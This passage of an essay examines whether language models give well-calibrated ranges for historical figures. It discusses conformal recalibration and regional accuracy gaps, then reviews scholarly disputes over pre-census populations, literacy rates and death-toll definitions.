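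Underconfidence is harder to explain with the tunnel. A slice can't be wider than the whole distribution, so the tunnel can make an interval too narrow but never too wide, and the wide distributions for salaries in Renda and colleagues' test must have another cause. The tunnel also has trouble explaining the direction of the errors. If slices fell at random on both sides of a well-placed distribution, the answers should be too high about as often as too low. But the answers on health in Hobor and colleagues' test were far too low, and the models in Renda and colleagues' test tended to overestimate in all three subjects. Both results suggest that the underlying distribution was in the wrong place.

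The tunnel hypothesis can be tested directly by asking a model the same question many times. With β = 0.65 and a stated confidence of 90 per cent, the lower bound of the model's range should vary between the 3rd and 38th percentiles of the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues proved that their method of combining repeated answers would work if the hypothesis is true, but they published no trial of the method.

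### Conformal recalibration

Conformal prediction corrects intervals without any theory of why they are wrong. It measures how badly a model's intervals missed on questions with known answers and widens new intervals accordingly. Epstein and colleagues used a version that works like this for populations, if one takes logarithms first:

1. Collect n populations with known values and have the model give an interval for each, with lower bound l and upper bound u.
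2. For each true value y, calculate a miss score, which is the larger of ln l − ln y and ln y − ln u. It is positive if the true value lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For every new question, divide the lower bound by e^q and multiply the upper bound by e^q.

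With 19 known populations and a 90 per cent target, the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so q is the 18th score. If that score corresponds to a factor of 1.5, a new interval of 40 to 80 million widens to about 27 to 120 million.

This works because, if the new population comes from the same pool as the 19 others, its miss score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has an 18/20, or 90 per cent, chance of taking one of the first 18 places, and in all those cases the widened interval contains the true value. This holds even if the model's original intervals are poor. However, a 99 per cent interval needs at least 99 known answers, because with fewer the position in step 3 would be beyond the end of the list.

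On the original tests, the correction brought the coverage of Epstein and colleagues' models almost exactly to the stated level and improved their average interval score at 99 per cent from 293 to 119. These scores are in powers of ten, so a score of 119 still means that the intervals were enormously wide, the few remaining misses were enormous, or both. With 500 calibration questions, the correction at 99 per cent equals the fifth-largest miss score, so a few extreme errors determine how much every other interval widens.

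Hobor and colleagues used a different formula, which scales with the width of each original interval. They calculated how far the truth lay from the point estimate, as a multiple of that width, and used 30 per cent of the answers to find the multiple needed for 95 per cent coverage. It was typically between 2 and 5. Their formula adds this multiple of the width on each side of the estimate, so the total width grows by a factor of four to ten, not the two to five they describe. For an estimate of 60 million with an interval of 40 to 80 million, a multiple of 2 would give a new interval of −20 to 140 million. The negative bound is a good reason to use logarithms for populations, and the new width suggests how little information the original interval contained.

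### Documented and undocumented societies

The argument about the 20 places depends on the questions being exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information and the new question could just as well have been one of the calibration questions. This assumption holds if someone shuffles a set of questions and splits it in two, as both groups of researchers did. It fails if the calibration set covers societies with a census and the new question is about a society without one, because which societies could go into the set depended on which records survived.

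Suppose the factor of 1.5 in the example came from well-documented countries. For societies that nobody counted, the widened "90 per cent" intervals might contain the true number only 60 per cent of the time, and nobody would notice, because there is no count to check them against.

Much milder changes can also weaken the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) used the same set of multiple-choice questions throughout but changed the conditions under which the model ran. In one comparison, coverage for the model Qwen2.5-7B was on its 70 per cent target when the model was calibrated and used under the same conditions. With the worst mismatch, coverage was almost 8 points too low. The average mismatch made it nearly 5 points too high, so the direction of the error is also hard to predict.

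For historical populations there is good reason to fear the harmful direction, because models are less accurate about some countries than others even on present-day statistics. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models on 11 World Bank statistics, including total population, for about 200 countries. The average relative error was about 0.32 for North America and roughly 1.5 times as high for sub-Saharan Africa. All 15 countries with the lowest errors had high incomes. The models were from 2023, and the best were much more accurate than average.

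The gap persists in much stronger models. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models the same 100 questions, mostly about demographic and health statistics, for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, answered 66 to 79 per cent correctly for the United Kingdom and the United States, but only 28 or 29 per cent for Nigeria. No model exceeded 31 per cent on the Nigerian questions in any of five languages. The Nigerian set is narrow, since 81 of its questions draw on a single survey report. But Claude Opus 5 did similarly poorly on statistics across all 54 African countries, answering 26 per cent of those questions correctly, compared with 98 per cent on politics and 96 per cent on culture.

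Afolabi and colleagues suspect that models do poorly on the Nigerian figures because of how they are published. The figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly ordinary prose. Age doesn't seem to matter much, since models did no better on three questions about the 2006 census than on questions about a 2024 survey. Estimates for lesser-known historical societies are often in the tables and appendices of specialist books, so models would probably have the same difficulty with them. A model may be able to name a kingdom's rulers and describe its people's beliefs but have almost no basis for estimating figures about them.

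These two studies measured accuracy, not intervals, and a model could make up for what it doesn't know about Nigeria by giving wider ranges. There is some evidence that models do this, since every model in Qin and Andriushchenko's test tended to give wider intervals where its estimates were worse. If so, a correction that scales with the original width, like Hobor and colleagues', would widen the intervals for obscure societies by more. But that would be enough only if width tracked error equally well for counted and uncounted societies. Renda and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty was a good guide to its errors on health but not reliably so on finance or salaries.

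### From these tests to historical populations

The case for expecting overconfidence about the distant past can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. When models cannot simply recall or look up a number, their intervals usually contain it less often than stated.
2. The models that people use now behave like the ones in the tests.
3. Estimating a historical population is a similar task.
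4. The conditions that made models do worse in the tests are at least as common in questions about the distant past.

If all four hold, a model's 90 per cent interval for a population that nobody counted probably has less than a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number.

The evidence for the first premise is strong because the shortfall appears in several companies' models and across school puzzles, survey statistics, causal effects and news. The salary data are an exception, so the premise includes the word "usually".

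It is less certain that current models behave like the tested ones. The models in *FermiEval* are now very old, and coverage has tended to improve with size and with each generation. Still, even with a search tool, the best result in any of these experiments was 11 points short of its target. Closing that gap would take a considerable improvement, and no published interval test shows whether a newer model has done so.

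The argument is weakest in assuming that the tasks are similar. Hobor and colleagues picked statistics that no publication contains, whereas scholars have published many estimates of Rome's population, and a model can repeat their range. Its interval would then be about as good as the scholars' own, even if the model estimates poorly. Texts about ancient populations also tend to discuss uncertainty at length, so a model trained on them may give wide ranges, as happened with salaries. This could well be true for Rome, but it is less plausible for societies on which little has been written. Even for Rome, the model would have to reproduce the whole range, and Pan and colleagues' finding that models mostly give one side of a disagreement suggests that they often won't.

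Questions about antiquity involve large numbers and thin documentation more often than the tests do. The models' trouble with large numbers in the news might come from the topics rather than the size of the numbers, and Qin and Andriushchenko did not separate the two. The effect of thin documentation is better established, but only for accuracy.

The argument therefore supports a direction but not a specific amount. The tests found coverage from 9 to 79 per cent, but they give no basis for predicting coverage on questions about the Han or the Inca empire, which could also fall outside that range.

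Only a direct test could narrow this down, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published one for populations before censuses. The nearest study is perhaps *Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Scalable Historical Data Annotation* (2024), which compared a model's political, economic and social data with two datasets compiled by people, covering 10,000 BCE to 2000 CE. The model's performance varied by region, as in the tests on modern countries. But this kind of comparison measures whether a model agrees with the experts who compiled the data, not whether its ranges are wide enough.

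## Population sizes before censuses

To judge whether a model's range for an uncounted population is wide enough, we need to know how uncertain the number is. The Caribbean island of Hispaniola, now Haiti and the Dominican Republic, is an extreme case. The main source for its population when Columbus arrived in 1492 is a report by the friar Bartolomé de las Casas, who put it at 4 million. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) found that modern scholars have derived figures between 60,000 and 8 million from this one report. The scholars disagreed about how many people had died before the first counts, what share of the population worked and whether to trust a tribute count from 1496.

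Population estimates for periods before censuses have structural uncertainty because scholars disagree about the method, so more data of the same kind does not narrow the range. In *Probabilistic Reconstruction of Paleodemographic Signals* (2024), Arthur, Chelazzi and colleagues distinguish this from random error, which shrinks as data accumulate. They estimated the ancient population of Cyprus from a dataset of 1,559 settlements. The island's long-term growth was clear, but the average number of people per settlement was estimated at 26, with a standard deviation of 22. Finding more settlements would not reveal how many people lived in each one. The researchers recommend combining different kinds of evidence, so that each can correct the others.

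### Roman Italy under Augustus

Rome's citizen counts were about 300,000 for most of the third and second centuries BCE. They rose to 463,000 in 86 BCE and about 900,000 in 70 BCE, after Rome granted citizenship to its Italian allies. The next surviving total, from 28 BCE under Augustus, is 4,063,000. A further grant of citizenship in the far north of Italy explains only part of this jump. Scheidel concludes that either the earlier counts missed a great many citizens or the later totals included kinds of people that the earlier ones left out.

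Supporters of the "low count", such as Beloch and the historian Peter Brunt, think that the totals covered only men aged 17 and over until Augustus added women and children. On this reading, mainland Italy had 5.5 to 6.5 million inhabitants in 14 CE, including 1 to 1.5 million slaves. Supporters of the low count also have to assume that few people lived north of the river Po and that the citizen population hardly grew between 70 and 28 BCE. No independent ancient evidence can confirm or refute these assumptions.

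Supporters of the "high count", chiefly Tenney Frank, Elio Lo Cascio and Geoffrey Kron, think the totals covered only adult men throughout. They therefore roughly triple the Augustan figures, and Lo Cascio estimated that Italy had 15 to 16 million people in 14 CE, including slaves. This reading implies that the earlier counts missed a large share of the citizens while the Augustan ones missed almost nobody. Scheidel argues that it also implies a much higher peak later. The total for 47 CE is about a million above the total for 14 CE, which would mean three million more citizens, and Italy's population would probably have reached 18 million or more.

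In *Counting Romans*, Hin (2009) proposes a reading between the low and high counts, in which the Augustan totals cover citizens of any age and sex who were legally independent, for example because their father had died. Scheidel calculates that this could give Italy some 11 million people in 28 BCE. But ACOUP puts the middle count only modestly above the low one, so people who accept Hin's reading may still disagree about the number.

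Scheidel checked the two main counts of Roman Italy's population, one low and one high, against city sizes, army recruitment, field surveys and how much food the land could produce. None of this evidence strongly favoured either count. Both are hard to reconcile with medieval populations. If the low count is right, northern Italy had about four times as many people in 1300 as under Augustus. If the high count is right, Roman Italy at its peak had at least 60 per cent more people than medieval Italy ever did. A Roman document explaining whom the officials counted would settle the question, but another field survey probably would not.

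In 2007 Scheidel considered the high count the least persuasive option, but he also thought the low count was hard to maintain. ACOUP accepts the lower numbers, which are 4 to 5 million free people under the Republic and about 6 million by the early empire. This 6 million excludes slaves, whereas Scheidel's 5.5 to 6.5 million includes them. If a chatbot answers "6 million" without saying whether slaves are counted, the reader cannot tell which estimate it is giving.

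### The Americas in 1492

Nobody recorded a full count of the Americas before Europeans arrived, and the first colonial counts came after epidemics had begun. Many estimates therefore start from a later number and work backwards:

population in 1492 = later population ÷ (1 − share lost)

Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, gives an Indigenous population of about 5.6 million for 1650. If the population had fallen by a third since 1492, it would have started at 8.4 million. A fall of 90 per cent would imply 56 million, and a fall of 95 per cent would imply 112 million. These results are close to the best-known low, middle and high estimates. The scholars who made those estimates did not all use this formula, but they argue so much about disease because, when losses are this heavy, another five percentage points can double the estimate.

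The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber published the low estimate, 8.4 million, in 1939. For North America, he added up figures for individual tribes from 1600 onwards, long after first contact with Europeans. Ángel Rosenblat's 1954 estimate of 13.4 million relied heavily on colonial censuses. For Central America, he projected the census figures back, assuming no significant change before the census date. Newson places both scholars in a sceptical school that minimised the effect of epidemics and dismissed early eyewitness accounts as exaggerated, generally without examining them critically.

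The high estimates came from two different calculations. In one, Woodrow Borah and Sherburne Cook used records of the tribute that communities in central Mexico paid to their rulers. To estimate population from these payments, they had to assume how much an average household paid, how many people lived in it and how many were exempt. They estimated 25.2 million people for central Mexico alone, which suggested more than 100 million for the hemisphere. In 1980, Zambardino examined the uncertainties in this approach and found a range of 2.2 to 28 million. Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró, in *Epidemics, Population and Tribute in New Spain in the 16th Century*, ask whether historians can still accept Cook and Borah's figures, which they call almost canonical.

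In 1966, Henry Dobyns estimated that the Indigenous population of the Americas before contact was 90 to 112.5 million. He took the lowest population that Indigenous peoples reached after contact, about 4.5 million in total, and multiplied it by 20 or 25. A ratio of 20 to 1 means that 95 per cent of the population had disappeared. Dobyns based that ratio on well-documented epidemics among peoples without immunity, and applied the same two ratios to every region from Canada to Argentina.

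Later research found that the ratio varied widely by region. Newson reports a decline of 3.4 to 1 in the central Andean highlands up to 1571, but 58 to 1 on the nearby coast. With 100,000 survivors, the first ratio implies an original population of 340,000 and the second implies 5.8 million. In Ecuador, the decline to 1600 was about 5 to 1 in the highlands and 21 to 1 on the coast. A single ratio for the whole hemisphere is therefore hard to defend, although these regional figures are also estimates and cover different periods.

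Historians dispute the severity of even the best-documented epidemic. Many believe that smallpox killed between a third and a half of the Aztec population in 1520. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* describes a challenge to this view by the historian Brooks, who argued that the outbreak was mild and that later writers had repeated a Franciscan myth. If Brooks was right, scholars would have less reason to assume catastrophic losses in places with poorer records. It is also unclear how often diseases spread ahead of the Europeans, as smallpox did when it reached the Andes before Pizarro's soldiers. Wherever this happened, the first European observers saw a population that had already shrunk.

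William Denevan's 1992 estimate of 53.9 million adds up the results of many regional studies. Newson thinks it would have more support than the extreme estimates, and that most researchers now consider the sceptical school's figures too low. Koch and colleagues reached a similar total, 60.5 million, from 119 published regional estimates. They added up every possible combination of one estimate per region, which produced about 2 × 10²⁸ totals, and took the median. The middle half of these totals ran from 44.8 to 78.2 million.

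That range contains only 50 per cent of the distribution, though it is easy to misread as a 90 per cent interval. If the distribution is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range is about 30 to 117 million. Even this is probably too narrow, because pairing every estimate with every other treats the regional errors as independent, so a low figure for Mexico is as likely to be paired with a high figure for the Andes as with a low one. But a scholar who underestimates the effect of disease will tend to underestimate the population of every region.

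Koch and colleagues also gave every estimate equal weight, whatever its quality. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025), a historian's blog post, objects that this biases the result upwards, because later counts limit how low the estimates can go but nothing limits how high. But the collection also includes older, low estimates that pull the result down. Koch and colleagues explain that these were made by treating colonial counts as if they described the population before contact. It is hard to tell which bias is larger.

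New kinds of evidence can reduce structural uncertainty. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021), a critique of McEvedy and Jones's 1978 population atlas, reports that population estimates for America north of Mexico once ran from 1.2 to 18 million and later narrowed to 1.2 to 6.1 million. Estimates based on the distribution of archaeological sites range from 2.8 to 5.7 million, which is within the narrower range. But after decades of work, the top of that narrower range is still about five times the bottom, and Guinnane does not attribute the disagreement to a lack of research.

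### Australia and Easter Island

Modern estimates of Australia's Aboriginal population in 1788, when British colonists arrived, run from 300,000 to 1.5 million, as the demographers John Caldwell and Thomas Schindlmayr noted in 2002. They report that it has proved impossible to calculate how many people the land could support, even though Aboriginal Australians had a stable way of life based on hunting and gathering. As in the Americas, any estimate depends heavily on how many people died of introduced diseases before anyone counted them.

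Even for a place as small as Easter Island, scholars disagree by a factor of five about the population when Europeans first landed in 1722. Some think it was about 3,000 and others about 15,000. In 2024 the archaeologist Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map the island's rock gardens, where people grew sweet potatoes among stones that protected the soil. They found that the gardens covered much less land than earlier studies had assumed, and concluded that the island could have supported only about 3,000 people. This is good evidence for the lower figure, though the result also depends on how much each garden yielded and how much food people got from the sea.

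### How errors multiply

Most of these estimates are products of several uncertain numbers. An archaeologist might multiply the area of a town by the number of houses per hectare and the number of people per house. Suppose the result is 60,000 and each of the three numbers could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. One can then combine them by adding the squares of their logarithms:

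combined factor = exp(√(3 × (ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 2.0

The range is then about 30,000 to 120,000. If all three errors go in the same direction, nothing cancels:

combined factor = 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4

The range is now about 18,000 to 200,000. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the combined factor is about 2.7. The errors may well be correlated in practice, because a scholar who believes a society was populous has some reason to choose the higher value each time. Arthur and colleagues warn that correlated errors do not average out.

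Historians want to know how many people the local grain could feed in Attica, the region around Athens. In 1988 Peter Garnsey gave a minimum, a likely and a maximum value for each of seven inputs, such as the barley yield and the share of land under grain. The likely values give 132,000 people. Jew and Lavan, in *Probabilistic Modelling in Ancient History*, calculated the results for all 2,187 combinations of these values. The results ranged from 23,000 to 500,000, and just over 80 per cent lay between 30,000 and 210,000.

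The main published estimates, by contrast, run only from 71,000 to 150,000. A model that gave this range would correctly report the disagreement among historians but could still be overconfident. The full set of combinations probably exaggerates the uncertainty, though, because it gives Garnsey's extreme values as much weight as the likely ones. Jew and Lavan recommend assigning probabilities to the inputs and simulating many possible cases, which gives a range wider than the published estimates but narrower than the full set of combinations.

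An estimate built from many uncertain inputs can still be useful. *The Spread of Roman Citizenship, 14-212 CE* (Lavan, 2016) uses about forty such inputs to estimate what share of free people in the Roman provinces were citizens just before the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly everyone. Lavan could not determine the share precisely but found it extremely unlikely to exceed a third. That limit is enough to challenge historians who think that citizenship was already widespread and that Caracalla's grant changed little. Similarly, a language model that can give only a wide range for a number could still give a firm answer about whether it exceeds a certain limit or is larger than another number.

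### What a calibrated answer would contain

A good answer specifies the date, the territory, who is counted, a range with a stated probability, and the assumption scholars disagree about. Without these details, two correct answers can seem to contradict each other. The table gives the details for the four main cases, with published estimates in place of the range.

| Case | Date and territory | People included | Published estimates | Main disagreement |
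|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Italy | 14 CE, mainland only | Everyone, including slaves | 5.5–6.5 million or 15–16 million | Did the Augustan totals include women and children? |
| The Americas | 1492, both continents and the Caribbean | Indigenous inhabitants | 8.4–112.5 million | How far did the population fall before the first usable counts? |
| Australia | 1788, whole continent | Indigenous inhabitants | 0.3–1.5 million | How many people died before anyone counted them? |
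| Easter Island | 1722, whole island | Everyone | 3,000 or 15,000 | How much food could the island produce? |

To turn published estimates into a 90 per cent interval, a model has to assign a probability to each competing view. For Roman Italy, a small difference in these probabilities can greatly change the upper bound, which should leave a 5 per cent chance of a higher number. If the model gives the high count a probability of 4 per cent and the low count the rest, the upper bound is about 6.5 million. If it gives the high count 10 per cent, the upper bound rises to between 15 and 16 million.

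ACOUP's view that the debate has largely settled is a reason to give the high count a low probability. But Scheidel cautions that scholarly acceptance can be a poor measure of merit, and the low count still requires northern Italy to have been very sparsely populated. The middle count also needs some probability. It therefore seems reasonable to give totals of 10 million or more a probability above 5 per cent, which would mean the 90 per cent interval has to extend past 10 million.

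An interval of 5.5 to 15.5 million for the population of mainland Italy in 14 CE would not show that most historians favour values near the bottom. A sentence can convey this better: "Mainland Italy probably had about 6 million inhabitants in 14 CE, including slaves, but if the Roman census counted only men, the number was 15 million or more."

### The midpoint between two camps

A model that has learned both estimates of Easter Island's population, 3,000 and 15,000, might average them and answer 9,000, which neither camp believes. That answer is three times the true figure if the population was 3,000, and 40 per cent too low if it was 15,000. An interval around the midpoint can be even worse, since "6,000 to 12,000" seems cautious but excludes both estimates.

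On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between the estimates of 3,000 and 15,000 for Easter Island is about 6,700, which is wrong by a factor of 2.2 whichever estimate is right. For a model that considers the lower estimate 80 per cent likely, the expected logarithmic error is 0.32 if it answers 3,000 and 0.80 if it answers 6,700. The midpoint does as well as the likelier estimate only when the two estimates are equally probable. It avoids the worst error, a factor of five, so it may suit someone who needs a single number for planning and needs to avoid a very large mistake, but it is misleading as a statement about Easter Island's past.

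A middle estimate can be sensible when independent evidence supports it. Denevan's 53.9 million for the Americas lies almost halfway between Kroeber's estimate and the centre of Dobyns's range, but Denevan reached it by adding up regional studies rather than by averaging them. For Roman Italy, the midpoint between the low and high counts is close to the 11 million that Scheidel derived from Hin's reading of the census. Scheidel found such a compromise appealing because it would bring Roman Italy closer to medieval population levels, but added that this does not make it correct. A model that answers "about 11 million" should therefore mention Hin's reading, because without it the number is only an average of two incompatible counts.

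## Literacy rates and the question of what is counted

Historians of literacy are often measuring different things, whereas scholars who disagree about Easter Island's population in 1722 are at least trying to estimate the same number. Two historians can accept each other's evidence completely and still publish very different literacy rates, because one counts everyone who could sign a name and the other counts only people who could read a book.

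The JCGM, an international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, calls this kind of problem definitional uncertainty, the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from "the finite amount of detail in the definition" of a quantity. It sets a practical minimum for the uncertainty of any measurement of that quantity, and better evidence cannot reduce it. A newly found document might remove much of the structural uncertainty about Italy's population by showing whether Rome's census of 28 BCE included women and children. However, no document can settle whether a widow who could write her initials but not read a sentence was literate, because the answer depends on how literacy is defined.

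### The ancient Mediterranean

Discussions of literacy in Greece and Rome usually start with a 1989 book by the historian William Harris. According to Kolb, in *Literacy in Ancient Everyday Life*, earlier scholars had generally thought literacy was fairly common, but Harris estimated it at little more than 10 per cent. He based this partly on what ancient societies lacked, such as a public school system.

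*Ancient illiteracy*, a paper on the uses of writing, notes that few scholars have challenged this central argument and that critics have mostly added nuance. Some critics have changed the definition of literacy. The historian Greg Woolf would define it as the ability to handle a complex system of graphic signs, which a significant number of people in antiquity could do. *Ancient illiteracy* looks at the signs on goods traded around the Roman Mediterranean and argues that people lacked the sign skills they needed about as rarely as people do today. Harris could accept that without changing his 10 per cent, because he would still count a dockworker as illiterate if he could not read a letter, even if he understood the marks on a jar well enough for Woolf to consider him competent.

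Other replies to Harris concern the evidence, so agreeing on a definition of literacy would not settle them. Roger Tomlin, for example, takes a slightly more positive view of literacy in Roman Britain, drawing on lead tablets from the temples at Bath and Uley and recently published wooden tablets from London.

Rates also depend on the base, the group of people the percentage is taken from. Sabine Hübner studied signatures on lease agreements from Roman Egypt, where people distinguished illiterates, "slow writers" who could sign their names, and skilled writers. At least 33 to 39 per cent of the men could sign, but the minimum for women who owned land was 0.32 to 1.2 per cent. For all women in Egypt, Hübner concludes that probably no more than 5 per cent could write. The figure of "a third" for Roman Egypt covers only men who appear in leases and includes all who could sign their names, so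 a reader who compares it with "10 per cent" for the ancient world may wrongly think that scholars disagree by a factor of three.

### Signatures in early modern England

In the 1970s the historian David Cressy measured literacy by counting how many court witnesses could sign their statements, a method that Past & Present's *The Rabble that Cannot Read* describes as "cunningly simple". The witnesses came from all levels of society and included women. Hill's *Counting signatures*, a review of Cressy's 1980 book, summarises his finding that about two-thirds of men and 90 per cent of women were illiterate in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. In London, female illiteracy had fallen to about 50 per cent by the end of the period.

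The main objection to measuring literacy by signatures is that schools taught reading before writing. Writing lessons began at eight or nine, by which time most children had left school for paid work, so many people may have learned to read but never to sign. McGill Library's *Chapbooks and Literacy* says Cressy's statistics likely grossly underestimate the number of readers. If so, the figures may still be accurate for signing but are far too low as a count of readers.

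Hailwood (2023), in *The Rabble that Can Write*, questions how closely reading and writing went together. In 1680 Frances Coward, a widow from Somerset, confirmed that she had written the letters "F C" on a will, but said she could not read or write. Hailwood thinks many people knew individual letters without being able to read words. They could still use the letters. A thatcher named David Webber, who suspected someone of stealing his hay, wrote "DW" on twelve tiny paper tickets and had his wife mix them into the stack. He later found three of them on his neighbour's land, where horses were eating the hay.

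Historians who measure literacy by signatures usually count people who made any other kind of mark as illiterate. Hailwood instead sorts marks by the pen skill they required, from full signatures through initials, pictures and crosses down to indistinct scrawls. Only 2 per cent of his sample were scrawls, so the same documents would give a low rate if "able to write" means signing in full and 98 per cent if it means making any deliberate mark.

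A literacy rate depends on who is counted, even when the definition of literacy stays fixed. Friends of Devon's Archives' *Introduction* to a set of oath rolls reports that 42 per cent of the people who swore could sign, with rates of 50.1 per cent for men and 22.7 per cent for women. These figures imply that about 70 per cent of the swearers were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall rate would have been 36 per cent. National estimates for 1714 are 45 per cent for men and 25 per cent for women, or 35 per cent on the same equal basis. Most of the gap between 42 per cent on the rolls and 35 per cent nationally therefore comes from the surplus of men.

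### Knowing characters in Qing China

Literacy in Chinese can be measured more finely by counting the characters a person knows. *Human capital in Qing China* (Xu, Foldvari and Van Leeuwen, 2013) cites the historian Evelyn Rawski's estimate that 30 to 45 per cent of men and 2 to 10 per cent of women had basic literacy in the late nineteenth century. *How the Primer-Literate Read Ming Steles* (Schneewind, 2019) cites an estimate by Wilt Idema, a scholar of Chinese fiction, that only 10 per cent of men could more or less understand a simple book or read at a higher level.

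Liu and Wen (2024), in *What Meant to Be a Literate in Qing China?*, trace the dispute mainly to what each scholar wanted to know. Rawski, a social and economic historian, was thinking of accounts and letters, and counted anyone who knew a few hundred characters as literate. Idema was thinking of novels and called such a person almost illiterate; his lowest grade of reader knew nearly 2,000 characters.

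To see what a few hundred characters were good for, Liu and Wen counted the different characters in surviving documents, mostly from southeastern China. One religious association's account book, kept from 1826 to 1930, contains 11,242 characters but only 397 different ones. Their estimates for common tasks are:

| Task | Different characters needed |
|---|---|
| Keeping accounts | 400–700 |
| Writing a simple letter | 600 or more |
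| Reading popular songs | 600–800 |
| Keeping a diary | 700 or more |
| Writing contracts | 800–1,200 |
| Reading vernacular novels | 3,000–4,000 |

The thresholds are rough, since one account book does not contain every character that another might use. Still, they show how much a literacy rate depends on which threshold a historian chooses. Schneewind notes that the three standard primers together taught 1,496 characters. A boy who had mastered all three could probably do everything in the table except read novels, so he would be literate by Rawski's standard but not by Idema's.

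Both estimates can be right, because Idema's 10 per cent would be part of Rawski's 30 to 45 per cent, but this does not show that either is. Schneewind cites Idema's figure in a discussion of the Ming dynasty, which ended in 1644, so some of the gap could also come from a real change over time. Xu and colleagues say that very little is known about literacy under the Qing apart from Rawski's scattered figures and some data on how accurately people stated their ages.

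A strict test can miss almost all practical literacy. In the 1930s Li Jinghan's team surveyed Ding County in northern China, testing people on ten characters picked at random from a primer of 1,032. The team counted people as literate only if they could read and write all ten. Liu and Wen point out that this standard could exclude people who knew 500 or 600 characters. It would exclude nearly all of them. Someone who knew 600 of the primer's characters, which is enough for a simple letter, had a chance of about (600/1,032)¹⁰, or 0.4 per cent, of knowing all ten. Even someone who knew 900 had only about one chance in four.

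At a conference in Edinburgh in 1925, the Chinese delegate Ling Bing blamed his country's high illiteracy figures on a strict definition of literacy that left out the many villagers who could keep daily accounts.

### Marking a range for "the literacy rate"

Suppose someone asks a model for the literacy rate in late Qing China, and it gives a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 15 per cent. If the answer key uses Idema's figure of 10 per cent, the interval contains it and the Winkler score is 10, the width of the interval. If the key uses 35 per cent, a figure within Rawski's range for men, the score is 10 + 20 × 20 = 410. If the key covers both sexes, Rawski's figures average out at 16 to 28 per cent, and the interval misses again by a smaller margin. The score depends on what the key's writer meant by "literacy rate", even though the model's answer and the historical evidence are the same in each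 case.

Scoring the interval fairly requires a question that specifies the definition of literacy, the population counted, the place and the date. "What percentage of men who married in England in 1840 signed the register?" specifies all four, and the answer is about two-thirds. But most readers want to know how many people could read, and the signing rate does not measure that.

One could reply that people seldom ask such precise questions, so a good answer should give a range that covers all the plausible meanings. This is sensible when a model has to give a single range and cannot ask what the person means. A narrow range based on an unstated definition would then be overconfident about what the person meant, even if it was reasonable for that definition.

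But a range that covers every meaning is hard to use. If the model considers Rawski's and Idema's standards equally likely, its interval for Chinese men must run from about 10 to 45 per cent, although 20 per cent fits neither estimate. Its calibration over many such questions would also depend on how often the markers had each definition in mind, so a model could do well by learning which definitions markers tend to use rather than by judging historical evidence.

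Giving a separate figure for each meaning is better: "Perhaps 10 per cent of men could read a simple book, while 30 to 45 per cent may have known the few hundred characters needed for accounts." A marker can then check each figure against its own answer key. "A simple book" is still not an exact standard, but a slightly wider range can reasonably allow for that.

The interval experiments with language models are of little use here, because many of their questions specified exactly what to count. A model could be well calibrated on such questions and still mix up signing, reading and writing when asked about literacy in the seventeenth century.

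### World literacy since 1820

Many people will see historical literacy as a single rising line on a chart, though the methods behind the figures vary a good deal. Our World in Data's *Literacy* (2013) gives a best estimate of 12 per cent for world literacy two centuries ago, while today about nine people in ten are literate. For earlier centuries, historians have counted signatures or inferred literacy from how many books people bought. Modern figures come from reading tests, years of schooling, or asking people whether they can read and write.

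Modern methods also differ from one another. Greece counts people as literate after six years of primary school and Paraguay after two. According to the Population Reference Bureau, a census taker in India normally asks the head of the household whether each member is literate, and the answer is usually yes for anyone who has had any schooling. Pinyin.info, a website about Chinese writing, discusses a 1996 test in China in which 24 per cent of adults failed to identify all the characters, though all were among the 1,500 that rural residents were supposed to know. That implies a literacy rate of at most 76 per cent, while the government was claiming 85.

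Even a series for one country can combine figures that aren't directly comparable. Our World in Data's *Historical literacy in England, by sex* takes its figures for 1580 to 1720 from church court witnesses in the diocese of Norwich, those for the 1640s to 1740s from court witnesses in northern England, and those for 1840 to 1860 from marriage registers for England as a whole. According to its notes, the figures are not nationally representative. About 39 per cent of men in the Norwich records could sign their names in the late sixteenth century, compared with two-thirds of English bridegrooms in 1840. Some of that increase may come from the change of place, or from age, since people marrying tend to be younger than court witnesses and so went to school more recently.

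The worldwide rise in literacy is real. In many countries in North Africa and the Middle East, less than a third of the older generation is literate, compared with more than 90 per cent of the younger one, and the figures for both come from the same data. The starting level is much less certain. China had roughly a third of the world's people in 1820. Xu and colleagues found that the level of education there stayed about the same from the eighteenth century into the 1920s, so Rawski's rates plausibly already applied in 1820. If they did, some 16 to 28 per cent of Chinese people were literate by her standard. By Idema's standard, about 5 per cent were, assuming that very few women qualified. Switching from one standard to the other for China alone would change the world estimate of 12 per cent by roughly four to eight percentage points.

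## Death tolls: too much precision and too much doubt

A death toll needs a definition, because the number of people who died in a war can mean the number soldiers killed, the number of deaths beyond those in normal years, or the number of people who had disappeared from the government's registers by the end. These numbers can differ by a factor of ten. Writers often present one as if it were another, and a model that has learned the figure without the method behind it can easily repeat the mistake. Models also cast doubt on tolls that historians have established well.

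### Killed, excess deaths and missing people

Imagine a province with 1,000,000 people on its tax register before a rebellion and 800,000 after it. Soldiers killed 20,000 people, and hunger and disease killed 60,000 more than they would have in peacetime. Families had 50,000 fewer children than usual, and another 70,000 people fled the province or hid from the tax collector. If births and normal deaths would otherwise have balanced, the three numbers are:

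people killed = 20,000

excess deaths = 20,000 + 60,000 = 80,000

missing from the register = 80,000 + 50,000 + 70,000 = 200,000

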